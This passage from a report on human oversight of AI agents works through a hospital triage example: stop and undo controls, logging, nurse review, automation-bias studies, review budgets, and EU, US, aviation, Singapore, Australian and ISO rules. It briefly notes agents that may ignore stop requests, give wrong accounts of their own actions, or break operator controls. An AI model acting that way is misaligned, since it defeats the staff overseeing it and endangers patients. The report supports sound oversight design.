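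| A person's decision | A patient's place in the queue changes only after the triage nurse on duty confirms it. Silence never counts as consent. | The queue stays the same after 100 proposals that nobody answers |
| Evidence | Each recommendation shows the main facts for and against it, with the source and time of each. | In 100 recommendations, every fact matches the record, no major fact is missing, and nurses typically need under 30 seconds to check |
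| Uncertainty and abstention | The agent shows the chance that the patient will get worse within an hour. It gives no recommendation if a vital sign is missing or over 30 minutes old. | It abstains on all 300 records with a missing or old reading, and 15% to 25% of at least 500 past patients it rated at 20% got worse |
| Tested explanations | The screen says "because" only for kinds of reason that passed the input-change test on this software version. | Changing the stated reason moves the risk estimate in the expected direction in at least 95 of 100 records |
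| Stop, override and undo | Any nurse can stop the agent with one action, refuse advice as easily as accept it, and restore the previous queue. | In 20 trials, some with a frozen program, the agent makes no function call more than five seconds after the stop, the old queue returns intact, and refusing takes no more clicks than accepting |
| Record | The system stores what the agent received, did and recommended, what the nurse saw and decided, the times and the software version. | An auditor can reconstruct 20 randomly chosen decisions without gaps |
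| Fallback | If the agent stops responding for a minute, the screen says so and staff switch to a written procedure. | In a drill with actors as patients, staff switch within two minutes and no urgent patient waits beyond the department's limit |

Some tests use 300 records because a perfect score on a small sample doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If an agent correctly refuses all 50 excluded patients in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is still nearly 6%. If it correctly refuses all 300, the limit falls to 1%.

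### Task, access and actions

The hospital knows the agent's error rates only for patients like those in its tests. An agent that does well on adults may misjudge children, whose hearts normally beat faster. If some patients are excluded, staff have to rank them by hand and merge the two lists. Staff tend to stop following limits like this. On a crowded night, someone might enter a 15-year-old boy as an adult to get a recommendation, and colleagues might do the same. The software should therefore take the age from the registration record. Cheng and colleagues also want a person to set and check an agent's scope, data sources and success criteria before it starts work.

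Narrow permissions limit the damage from mistakes that nobody foresaw. They also create work for the IT staff, who have to set up a separate login and approve each new type of record, and the agent may perform worse without a type of record they didn't approve. Staff may be tempted to avoid this work by connecting the agent through a doctor's account, which would also let it request scans. They may also forget to remove a permission granted for a trial, so each permission should expire unless someone renews it.

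In a study from the software company SAP, 95% of survey participants wanted a person to confirm any critical business decision before an agent takes it (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, 2026). Interviewees' examples included spending above a set limit and choosing a supplier. This doesn't show that confirmation prevents mistakes. The examples suggest that a confirmation requirement should list specific actions, since people may disagree about what is "critical".

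Confirming a change takes the nurse time and attention and can delay care. A symbolic guardrail can enforce confirmation, but it can only detect which login was used. If a nurse goes on a break without logging out and a colleague confirms three changes, the record will attribute them to the nurse on break. A badge reader at the screen would largely solve this.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could offer several options instead of one to accept or reject, and could group related actions for review. If new blood results affect eight patients, the nurse could compare the old and new queues side by side instead of answering eight requests. But one click could then move all eight patients, so the nurse should still separately confirm each patient who moves down the queue.

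### What the nurse sees

Evidence helps most when checking it is easier than redoing the task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance under that condition. A nurse can quickly check "Oxygen 91% at 14:10" by following a link to the reading, but would have to assess the patient from scratch to check "concerning overall picture". The supplier has to link every fact to its source, which takes work when the facts come from free text. The agent also has to show facts that count against its recommendation, because it could otherwise mislead the nurse with true statements, for example by citing a normal pulse and leaving out the chest pain.

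A stated probability can help the nurse decide how closely to look. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study in which showing a model's confidence helped people judge how much to trust its house price estimates.

Abstention takes up staff time. If the agent gives no recommendation for 100 of the week's 1,000 patients and each then takes a nurse two extra minutes, that adds 3 hours and 20 minutes of work. Abstention can also make a supplier's figures look better. Suppose those 100 patients include 8 of the 10 urgent patients the agent would have missed and none of the 90 it finds. The agent then finds 90 of the 92 urgent patients it rates, so the supplier can report 98% instead of 90%. The hospital should always ask for the abstention rate along with the accuracy.

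Before deployment, the hospital should also define when the agent must abstain. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, describe a hypothetical agent that mistakes a harmless irregular heartbeat for cardiac arrest and gives the patient an electric shock, because it has no category for "unknown". They propose that a person take over when a risk score, based partly on how users have responded to the agent, exceeds a threshold. In their simulations, this rule nearly eliminated silent failures, while a method that relied on sensors alone had a silent failure rate of 96%. They also applied the rule to recorded runs of seven language models on 208 harmful tasks. It meaningfully increased refusals only for the two models that already refused more than 80% of the tasks, so a handover rule cannot replace a well-behaved model.

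Explanations need a similar limit. Because the language-model agent did poorly in the hint test, its screen should list "facts from the record" without claiming that they produced the ranking. Nurses may find a bare list less helpful, and the supplier may find it harder to sell. This requirement can fail unnoticed after an update if a new model generates the reasons but the test result on file is for the old one.

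### Stopping, recording and carrying on

A stop button should act from outside the agent, for example by cancelling its login, so that it works even when the program has frozen. It shouldn't rely on a message asking the agent to stop, because the agent might not respond. Nurses also need ways to pause the agent, correct its course or switch off one function. Engineers have to build these controls, and staff have to rehearse with them. Stopping the agent can itself do harm if the software has removed a patient from one place in the queue but not yet added them to another. The undo function should also cover anything else the agent started, such as a draft scan request.

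Refusing advice should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A form that makes nurses justify every refusal but no acceptances would have the same effect. If the hospital wants reasons, it can ask for them in a random sample of both refusals and acceptances.

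After an accident, an investigator needs to know what was on the nurse's screen at 2:14 a.m., so the log must keep each recommendation even after the agent revises it. The surrounding software should produce this record, because an agent's own account may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw log. The log also has to be understandable, so the auditor's test is to reconstruct decisions, not just to find the files. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, for nurses as well as patients, since the log shows how fast each nurse works.

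A fallback is necessary because any software can fail, sometimes without an obvious sign. If the agent stops updating, its last ranking may stay on the screen and look current, so the screen should remove outdated rankings. The hospital has to pay for regular drills. It should also keep the procedure on paper, or staff may lose it in the same computer failure that stopped the agent.

### Five requirements for the staff

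The nurse can't make good use of these controls without enough skill, time and freedom to refuse.

| Requirement | Passes if | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence: only nurses who can triage without the agent may supervise it | The nurse, working alone, finds at least 45 of the 50 urgent patients among 200 past cases | About a day per nurse | Temporary staff on night shifts skip the test |
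| Authority: nurses can refuse any recommendation without permission | An auditor finds no target, bonus or appraisal that rewards acceptance | Some refusals will be wrong | A waiting-time target penalises nurses who stop to check |
| Time: the rota includes the time that reviews need | Measured over two weeks, the time available is enough on 95% of shifts | 15 hours of nursing a week | Managers send the reviewer to cover another job |
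| Practice: each nurse works two shifts a month without seeing the agent's advice | The rota shows the shifts, and the nurse passes the competence test again every six months | Patients on those shifts may lose the benefit of the agent | Managers cancel practice on busy days |
| Rotation: nobody reviews recommendations for more than two hours without changing tasks | The log shows no longer session | More handovers, which can lose information | The only trained nurse on duty has to carry on |

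A nurse who can't triage alone has little basis for judging the agent, and one who gets into trouble for refusing its advice will soon stop refusing it. Nurses need practice to keep their skills and rotation to stay attentive. A hospital that can afford only one of these should probably choose rotation, since the evidence for loss of attention is stronger, though practice also prepares nurses to work when the agent fails. To protect patients on practice shifts, the agent can run in the background and alert a second nurse if it flags someone the first nurse has left waiting.

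Several of these measures come from Mitchell and colleagues, who list many others. They want reviewers not to benefit personally from approving the agent's output, which would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on shorter queues. They also recommend training people to tell fluent answers from correct ones and to notice when their attention is flagging.

They also propose looking for signs of careless review. Reviewers may be tiring if they spend less time on each case but approve as many as before, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The hospital could also check whether the agent's answers become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. For example, a nurse who knows that quick approvals attract attention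 may leave each case open for a minute without reading it more carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues don't think any single measure is enough. They point out that breaks, rotation and audits still work when a reviewer is too tired to judge well, because they don't depend on that judgement. They drew the measures from earlier research and did not test them in combination.

### Advice first or the nurse's own judgement first

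The agent can show its recommendation as soon as the nurse opens a record, or only after the nurse has entered their own judgement. Asking for a judgement first is a "cognitive forcing function", a prompt meant to make people think before they accept an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such prompts on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

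| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | With a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts helped people resist wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Prompts hardly changed the overall score, so they presumably also made people a little less likely to follow correct advice. The three prompts did not differ significantly in their effects. Participants rated the system as more complex with a prompt, and the more they liked a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs.

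In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 US doctors. The doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4, which also compared its answers with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%.

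Doctors who saw the advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). They were also about a minute faster per case, although this difference could be due to chance. Among doctors who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the advice and fell in 12.

These results don't contradict the meal experiment. The doctors' AI was usually right, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so the doctors had less to gain from resisting it. Showing nurses the advice first may be better if the main danger is that they ignore good advice, but they should answer before seeing it if the main danger is that they accept bad advice.

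The trial also exposed a flaw in the answer-first design. Doctors pasted their own answers into the program along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first and 3% of the time when the AI had. Telling the AI to ignore the doctor's answers did not reliably prevent this. The triage agent should therefore produce its recommendation from the record alone, before it has access to the nurse's judgement.

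*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tests a method that doesn't show people the AI's advice at all. One person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations using over 41,000 recorded judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, this method was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

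The method does better because people too often reject good advice. When the AI was right and a person's first answer was wrong, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, but an independent second person agreed with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method was 11.9 points less accurate than people who had the AI's advice. In triage, the worst of those errors would happen when the agent and the nurse both overlooked an urgent patient, because no second person would look at that patient.

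Prompts have other drawbacks. The review *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which prompts made automation bias worse, and it also mentions alert fatigue among doctors. A nurse may also learn to tap "can wait" every time just to reveal the advice. The screen should offer "not sure" as an answer before the advice appears. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice made people less willing to admit uncertainty, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy did not fully reverse the effect.

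When an agent proposes a plan, a prompt can direct the user to the plan's weak points. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes one prompt that asks the user to name an assumption behind a step, and another that asks what would happen if the most critical step changed or failed. Before the nurse approves "check blood results, then rank", a prompt could require the nurse to say what the agent should do if the laboratory system is down. People can also settle such questions before there is any result to sway them, as in the research workflow that *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes.

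For triage, we would ask the nurse for a quick judgement first, because accepting a wrong "can wait" could be fatal. But an alarm for immediate danger, such as very low oxygen, should appear at once.

### Fifteen hours for 1,000 recommendations

In this example, a full review takes two minutes, during which the nurse compares the recommendation with the record and, if necessary, looks at the patient again. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations a week this way takes over 33 hours. If the department has only 15 hours, it can spend 54 seconds on each recommendation. Alternatively, it can fully review 450 and leave the other 550 unreviewed, but then the agent in effect decides about those 550 patients.

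It isn't clear whether 54 seconds is enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias and suggests the effect may depend on the task, so the hospital should test its own nurses at that speed. It also has to plan for busy periods, because 15 hours a week is only about two hours a day and patients don't arrive evenly.

As a compromise, the nurse could spend 30 seconds on every patient, which takes 500 minutes. The remaining 400 minutes would allow another 90 seconds each for 266 patients. Which patients get this extra time matters a great deal for the 10 urgent patients the agent misses each week.

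| Who gets a full review | Full reviews | Missed urgent patients among them |
|---|---|---|
| All 180 flagged patients and 86 others at random | 266 | About 1 of 10 |
| Patients chosen at random from all 1,000 | 266 | About 3 of 10 |
| All 180 flagged patients and the 86 others closest to the agent's cut-off | 266 | 6 of 10, if the agent was unsure about those 6 |
| Patients on whom the nurse's quick judgement and the agent disagree | 188 | 8 of 10, if the nurse's errors are unrelated to the agent's |

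Reviewing every flagged patient spends most of the time on people the agent has already picked out. Choosing patients at random finds more of those the agent missed, but leaves 132 flagged patients with only a quick look. Choosing patients near the cut-off works if the agent tends to be unsure when it is wrong, but it won't find a patient whom the agent confidently rated as safe.

In the last method, if the nurse's 30-second look picks out 80% of urgent patients and 10% of the others, the nurse and agent would disagree about 188 patients. These are 8 urgent patients flagged only by the nurse, 18 urgent patients flagged only by the agent, and 162 non-urgent patients, half flagged only by the nurse and half only by the agent. Reviewing all 188 brings the total to about 13 hours, so this method also takes the least time.

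Its weakness is that nurses and agents may overlook the same patients. In Berger and colleagues' data, when the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. If the nurse notices only 4 of the 10 missed patients, reviewing patients near the cut-off would work better. The department could use its two spare hours to review 78 more patients, some near the cut-off and some at random. Random checks will rarely find a missed patient in any given week, but over a year they show how often the nurse and agent make the same mistake.

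Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, study the similar question of when an agent should ask for help. They show that the best rule is to estimate the chance that help would improve the answer and ask when that chance is above a threshold. This differs from asking whenever the agent is unsure, because the helper may not know either. Their method also asks at random in a small share of cases below the threshold, because it can learn whether help was useful only by getting it. In four kinds of task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method asked for help less often than the model did when deciding for itself, with a similar or lower error rate.

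They limit the share of cases in which the agent went ahead alone although help would have improved its answer. A hospital should calculate this error rate separately for urgent patients. Suppose a full review always gives the right answer, and the department reviews all flagged patients and those near the cut-off. The reviews correct all 90 false alarms and 6 of the 10 missed urgent patients. Only 4 of the 100 wrong recommendations remain, but they are 40% of the urgent patients the agent missed.

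### How the list changes with the product

The requirements for staff are the same for the points score and the language-model agent, and with either one a nurse must decide before the queue changes. Several other requirements are much easier to meet with the points score.

| Requirement | Points score | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest permissions | Reads oxygen, pulse, age and chest pain | Reads a fixed list of records, with no web access and a limit on function calls |
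| Uncertainty | Someone has to measure how many patients with each score needed urgent care | Testers have to compare its stated percentages with outcomes, again after each update |
| Abstention | Code checks four inputs | Code checks the vital signs, and testers also try notes that contradict each other |
| Explanations | The sum is the explanation | The screen lists facts and does not claim that they caused the ranking |
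| Stop | Staff switch off the display | The stop has to work in the middle of a series of function calls |
| Record | Four inputs, the total and the version | Every function call, the text it returned, the model version and each recommendation shown |
| Fallback | A printed copy of the points table | The points score |

The hospital has to test the points score on its own past visits even if it buys the language-model agent, because that score would be its fallback.

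The points score may also save review time. If reading four numbers instead of a paragraph shortens the quick look from 30 seconds to 20, the same 15 hours would allow 340 full reviews instead of 266.

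## What laws and standards require

A hospital can choose most of its own requirements, but laws and standards add others. Whether these apply can depend on how the agent decides, how much its user can see, what role it has, or what people use it for. Because the rules differ by place, the same triage agent can have a different legal status in Boston than in Berlin.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and binds suppliers and users throughout the EU, although many of its duties start later. It doesn't define an agent. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, but the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

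Whether the Act applies depends partly on the agent's decision process. Article 3 defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so an agent that only gives advice can qualify. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote. The triage points score is probably outside the Act if doctors chose its weights by hand, but it may be covered if a program calculated them from patient records. The supplier doesn't know who chose the weights, so the hospital can't tell whether the Act covers the score.

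The benefits office's payment rule is probably outside the Act too, despite the harm it can do. Other laws may still cover it.

For systems the EU AI Act covers, the duties depend mainly on how the system is used. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that count, including credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and emergency patient triage. Article 6 exempts some systems on the list, such as those that only do preparatory work for a person's assessment, but not systems that profile people, for example by predicting their health. The language-model triage agent does this, so it would be high-risk even if it were more transparent and even though the nurse makes every decision.

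The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A triage agent could belong to both groups, so a hospital should plan for the earlier date.

| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Supplier | Build the system so that the hospital can interpret its output. Supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and logs. |
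| 14, human oversight | Supplier | Build the system so that staff can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. |
| 26, use | Hospital | Follow the instructions. Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell patients that it helps make decisions about them. |

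Under Article 13, information goes to the hospital, not the patient. Article 86 will give patients a separate right to ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. The hospital would have to explain what part the agent played and the main elements of the decision. A patient who waited four hours could learn more from that explanation than from the public levels of IEEE 7001.

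Unlike most laws, Article 14 names automation bias, but it only requires that staff be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since errors in a language model's advice still lowered the scores of the trained doctors in Pakistan. The article also sets no minimum for how much wrong advice staff must catch, so Green's criticism of laws that rely on untested human checks applies to it.

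More precise requirements should come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. One of them, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed the postponement partly because such standards were late. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but once the EU lists one in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a supplier who follows it meets the matching parts of the Act. A hospital told that a supplier complies with "the EU oversight standard" should therefore check whether the Official Journal lists that standard.

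The Act already bans AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required transparency for systems that interact with people or generate content. If the hospital added a chatbot to ask arriving patients about their symptoms, the chatbot's supplier would have to make sure the patients knew it was AI. The developer of the underlying model may have further duties if the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can consider the model's autonomy and use of functions when making that decision.

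### US rules on clinical decision support

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product can depend on the product's transparency. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that still counts as a device may need FDA clearance or approval before sale, depending on its risk.

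The law is binding. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is final guidance on how the agency interprets it, and the guidance itself doesn't bind anyone. In the version of 29 January, FDA (2026) sets out four conditions, and software has to meet all of them to escape device status:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
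2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, FDA recommends that suppliers state the product's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they developed and tested the method, and what the tests found. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. FDA applies these recommendations to all software, however complex, even if its method is secret. A neural network could therefore meet the condition if its supplier disclosed enough.

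Two of FDA's examples show that disclosure can determine whether software counts as a device. Both products search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. In both cases the decision isn't urgent, and the user has the time and training to assess the studies. The cancer product is not a device because its supplier provides the full study reports, and the software identifies the studies that most closely match the patient and shows the warnings for each drug. The depression product omits this information, so it is a device. Its supplier might be able to change that classification without changing the ranking method.

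A third example is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, but doctors can't see which inputs it considers or which variables most influenced its advice. They also lack details of the development and test data, so they can't judge whether the results apply to their own patients. For these reasons, the FDA counts the program as a device.

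### The triage agent under FDA's conditions

Good disclosure doesn't exempt software from device requirements if the decision it supports is urgent. The FDA considers that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight and blood pressure can avoid device requirements, but it is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

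FDA's line is not always clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that FDA moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but still didn't define "time-critical".

The triage agent is not a borderline case, because it estimates whether a patient will get worse within an hour.

| Condition | Points score | Language-model agent |
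|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Probably met, because it uses one reading of each vital sign | Doubtful, because it also uses trends, such as oxygen falling over 40 minutes |
| Medical information | Probably met | Met for notes and single test results, but doubtful for trends |
| Supports judgement without directing it | Doubtful, because "see first" is close to an instruction | Doubtful for the same reason |
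| Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Not met, because the decision is urgent |

Both products are therefore probably devices when used in an emergency department. FDA treats its two closest examples as devices: software that warns staff of a possible stroke or sepsis, and a stroke program that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke centre. The first row also shows that a more informative input can change a product's status. FDA generally doesn't count a routine pulse reading as a pattern, but it does count hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate.

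Suppose the hospital adapts both products to recommend either physiotherapy or a surgeon for patients with long-term back pain. This resembles another of FDA's examples, for which the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if the software meets the other conditions. Since nobody has to decide within minutes, whether FDA would enforce those requirements depends on disclosure.

The points score might still fail, even though a doctor can add up the points in seconds. FDA recommends that suppliers disclose how the method was developed and its test results, but nobody knows where these points came from, and nobody has tested them on these patients.

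The language-model agent's screen lists facts from the record without claiming that they caused the recommendation. That is honest, but FDA counted the lack of information about influential variables against the mammogram program, so a supplier could be tempted to add persuasive reasons to the screen to avoid device status. The guidance mentions usability testing in some cases but doesn't recommend testing whether the displayed reasons are the real ones, so a hospital should require that test itself.

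A buyer should also be careful with the phrase "not a medical device" in a sales brochure. It may mean that the supplier discloses a lot, but it also means that FDA hasn't reviewed the product's accuracy. The exclusion from the device definition covers only software for health care professionals, so a version that gave recommendations directly to patients would be a device, however well it explained them.

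### Aviation's levels

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes a four-level scale based on the agent's role. The last column applies these levels to the emergency department.

| Level | What the AI does | Equivalent in triage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Compiles figures on waiting times for the archive |
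| 1 | Assists a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Recommends whom to see first |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically in cooperation with a person who oversees it | Reorders the queue while a nurse watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Runs the queue overnight |

A tool-like agent belongs at level 1. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes sublevel 1B, which covers helping people make decisions. An agent that took consequential actions at level 2 would no longer be a tool, even if a person oversaw it.

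Requirements can depend on whether someone checks an AI tool's output, as well as on the tool's level. For AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work, EASA proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

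FDA considers whether a professional could review the basis of a recommendation, while EASA considers whether someone actually verifies the result. EASA's test would be harder for the triage department to meet, because the department has time to fully review fewer than half of the agent's recommendations. By EASA's reasoning, the agent would need qualification.

EASA also warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" A hospital could ask a supplier the same question, and then ask what the nurse should do when 20 patients arrive at once.

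Most of EASA's AI framework is still a proposal. In November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, draft specifications on trustworthy AI that follow the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications prepare the industry for rules on levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third concept paper, which adds level 3 and covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and comments on it closed on 12 August.

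Suppliers still have reason to read these drafts because EASA expects its concept paper to support future rulemaking. Existing aviation safety law remains binding whether or not a product contains AI.

### NIST's work on agents

The US standards institute NIST began its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February to produce voluntary guidelines that industry can turn into standards. NIST has no power to impose requirements on hospitals in this field. The initiative also supports open protocols for agents and research on security and identity. NIST began by inviting comments on agent security until 9 March and on agents' identity and authorisation until 2 April.

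Several publications on agents and related subjects have followed. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. Booth (2026) continues the series in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Identity matters for a tool-like agent because, if the triage agent shares a doctor's login, no one can tell from the log which of them requested a scan.

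In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's controls. The practices cover preparation, monitoring, evidence, shutdown, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to those that deploy such agents. A triage agent that can only read records and write drafts is very different from these agents.

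In November, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring "uplift". Researchers generally use the word to mean how much access to AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST's recent documents use where earlier ones used "AI". The centre responsible for the initiative has accordingly changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, so its guidance may appear under either name.

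### Singapore's framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives more specific advice on how to divide work between people and agents. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

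The framework concentrates on agents built on generative AI. It mentions agents that follow fixed rules, but its advice is for products like the language-model triage agent rather than the points score. How strict the controls should be depends mostly on the agent's use, access and autonomy. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare. This suits a tool-like agent well. IMDA prefers controls in the software to instructions in a prompt. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

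In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos set these limits by scoring each type of IT request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
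| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer has to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible, which seems optimistic for access requests. Staff can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but by then someone may have read a confidential file. A hospital that copied this scheme would have to put access to patients' records in a stricter group.

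IMDA also recommends checking whether oversight still works. Organisations can track how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate or a very short response time may mean people are approving actions without reviewing them.

These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of the triage agent's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the nurse overrules 100. If the nurse overrules exactly the wrong ones, every patient ends up correctly classified. If the nurse picks at random, about 90 of the overruled recommendations were right and 10 were wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 82%. The override rate is 10% in both cases, so it can prompt a closer look at the reviewers but can't show whether they are correcting the agent's mistakes.

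Singapore's IMDA is also developing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

### Australia's addendum

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has written an addendum on AI agents to the federal government's technical standard for AI. It is for government agencies and doesn't bind private suppliers, although an agency could write the addendum's criteria into a contract. Its eight statements, AGT.1 to AGT.8, cover subjects including governance, memory, evaluation and monitoring, and each has more detailed criteria.

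The wording separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. In its criteria for designing agents, the Digital Transformation Agency puts these measures under "must":

- a narrow scope and a unique identity for each agent
- access only to the information and functions the agent needs
- guardrails on inputs, functions and outputs
- minimum technical requirements for kill switches.

Approval for high-impact functions, human review at decision points and safeguards that stop an agent from bypassing approval are only "should" criteria. For a tool-like agent, they should rank above a kill switch, because required approval can prevent an action, while a kill switch stops the agent only after someone notices a problem. An agency that buys an AI agent to advise its benefits officers should therefore treat all three as mandatory.

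The addendum suggests an even weaker form of human oversight as an example, a "human-on-the-loop" model in which the system runs autonomously and people step in when needed. This corresponds to medium autonomy on the OECD's scale and would allow an agent to stop a claimant's payments unless an official intervened.

Under the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Classification system for AI use*, agencies subject to the government's AI policy have to classify what they use AI for. The decision-making category includes systems that "substantially and directly inform" a decision affecting someone's rights or interests. Its examples include risk scores, case triage and recommendations to human decision-makers. An agency therefore can't classify an AI system that advises on benefits decisions as "workplace productivity" just because an official signs the decision letter.

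### ISO and IEC standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish voluntary standards, which become mandatory only if a law or contract requires them. Their vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines an AI agent broadly as any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. Both triage products could meet this definition, including the points score that may be outside the AI Act.

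ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is the standard suppliers are most likely to mention, because outside auditors can certify a company against it. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A certificate is some evidence that the supplier is well organised, but it doesn't give the triage agent's error rate or show that the agent complies with the AI Act.

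Other documents are more relevant to tool-like agents. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) provides a common way to describe what suppliers disclose about an AI system, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers how people can keep or regain control of an automated AI system. ISO and IEC have also been drafting guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. A hospital could use the first two to write clearer contract terms, but it would still have to choose its own limits for errors and review times.

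### Where the rules agree and conflict

A supplier that sells the triage agent in several countries can't rely on one label in all of them. The hospital has to set its own pass marks where the rules don't set any.

| Subject | Position of the laws and standards | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
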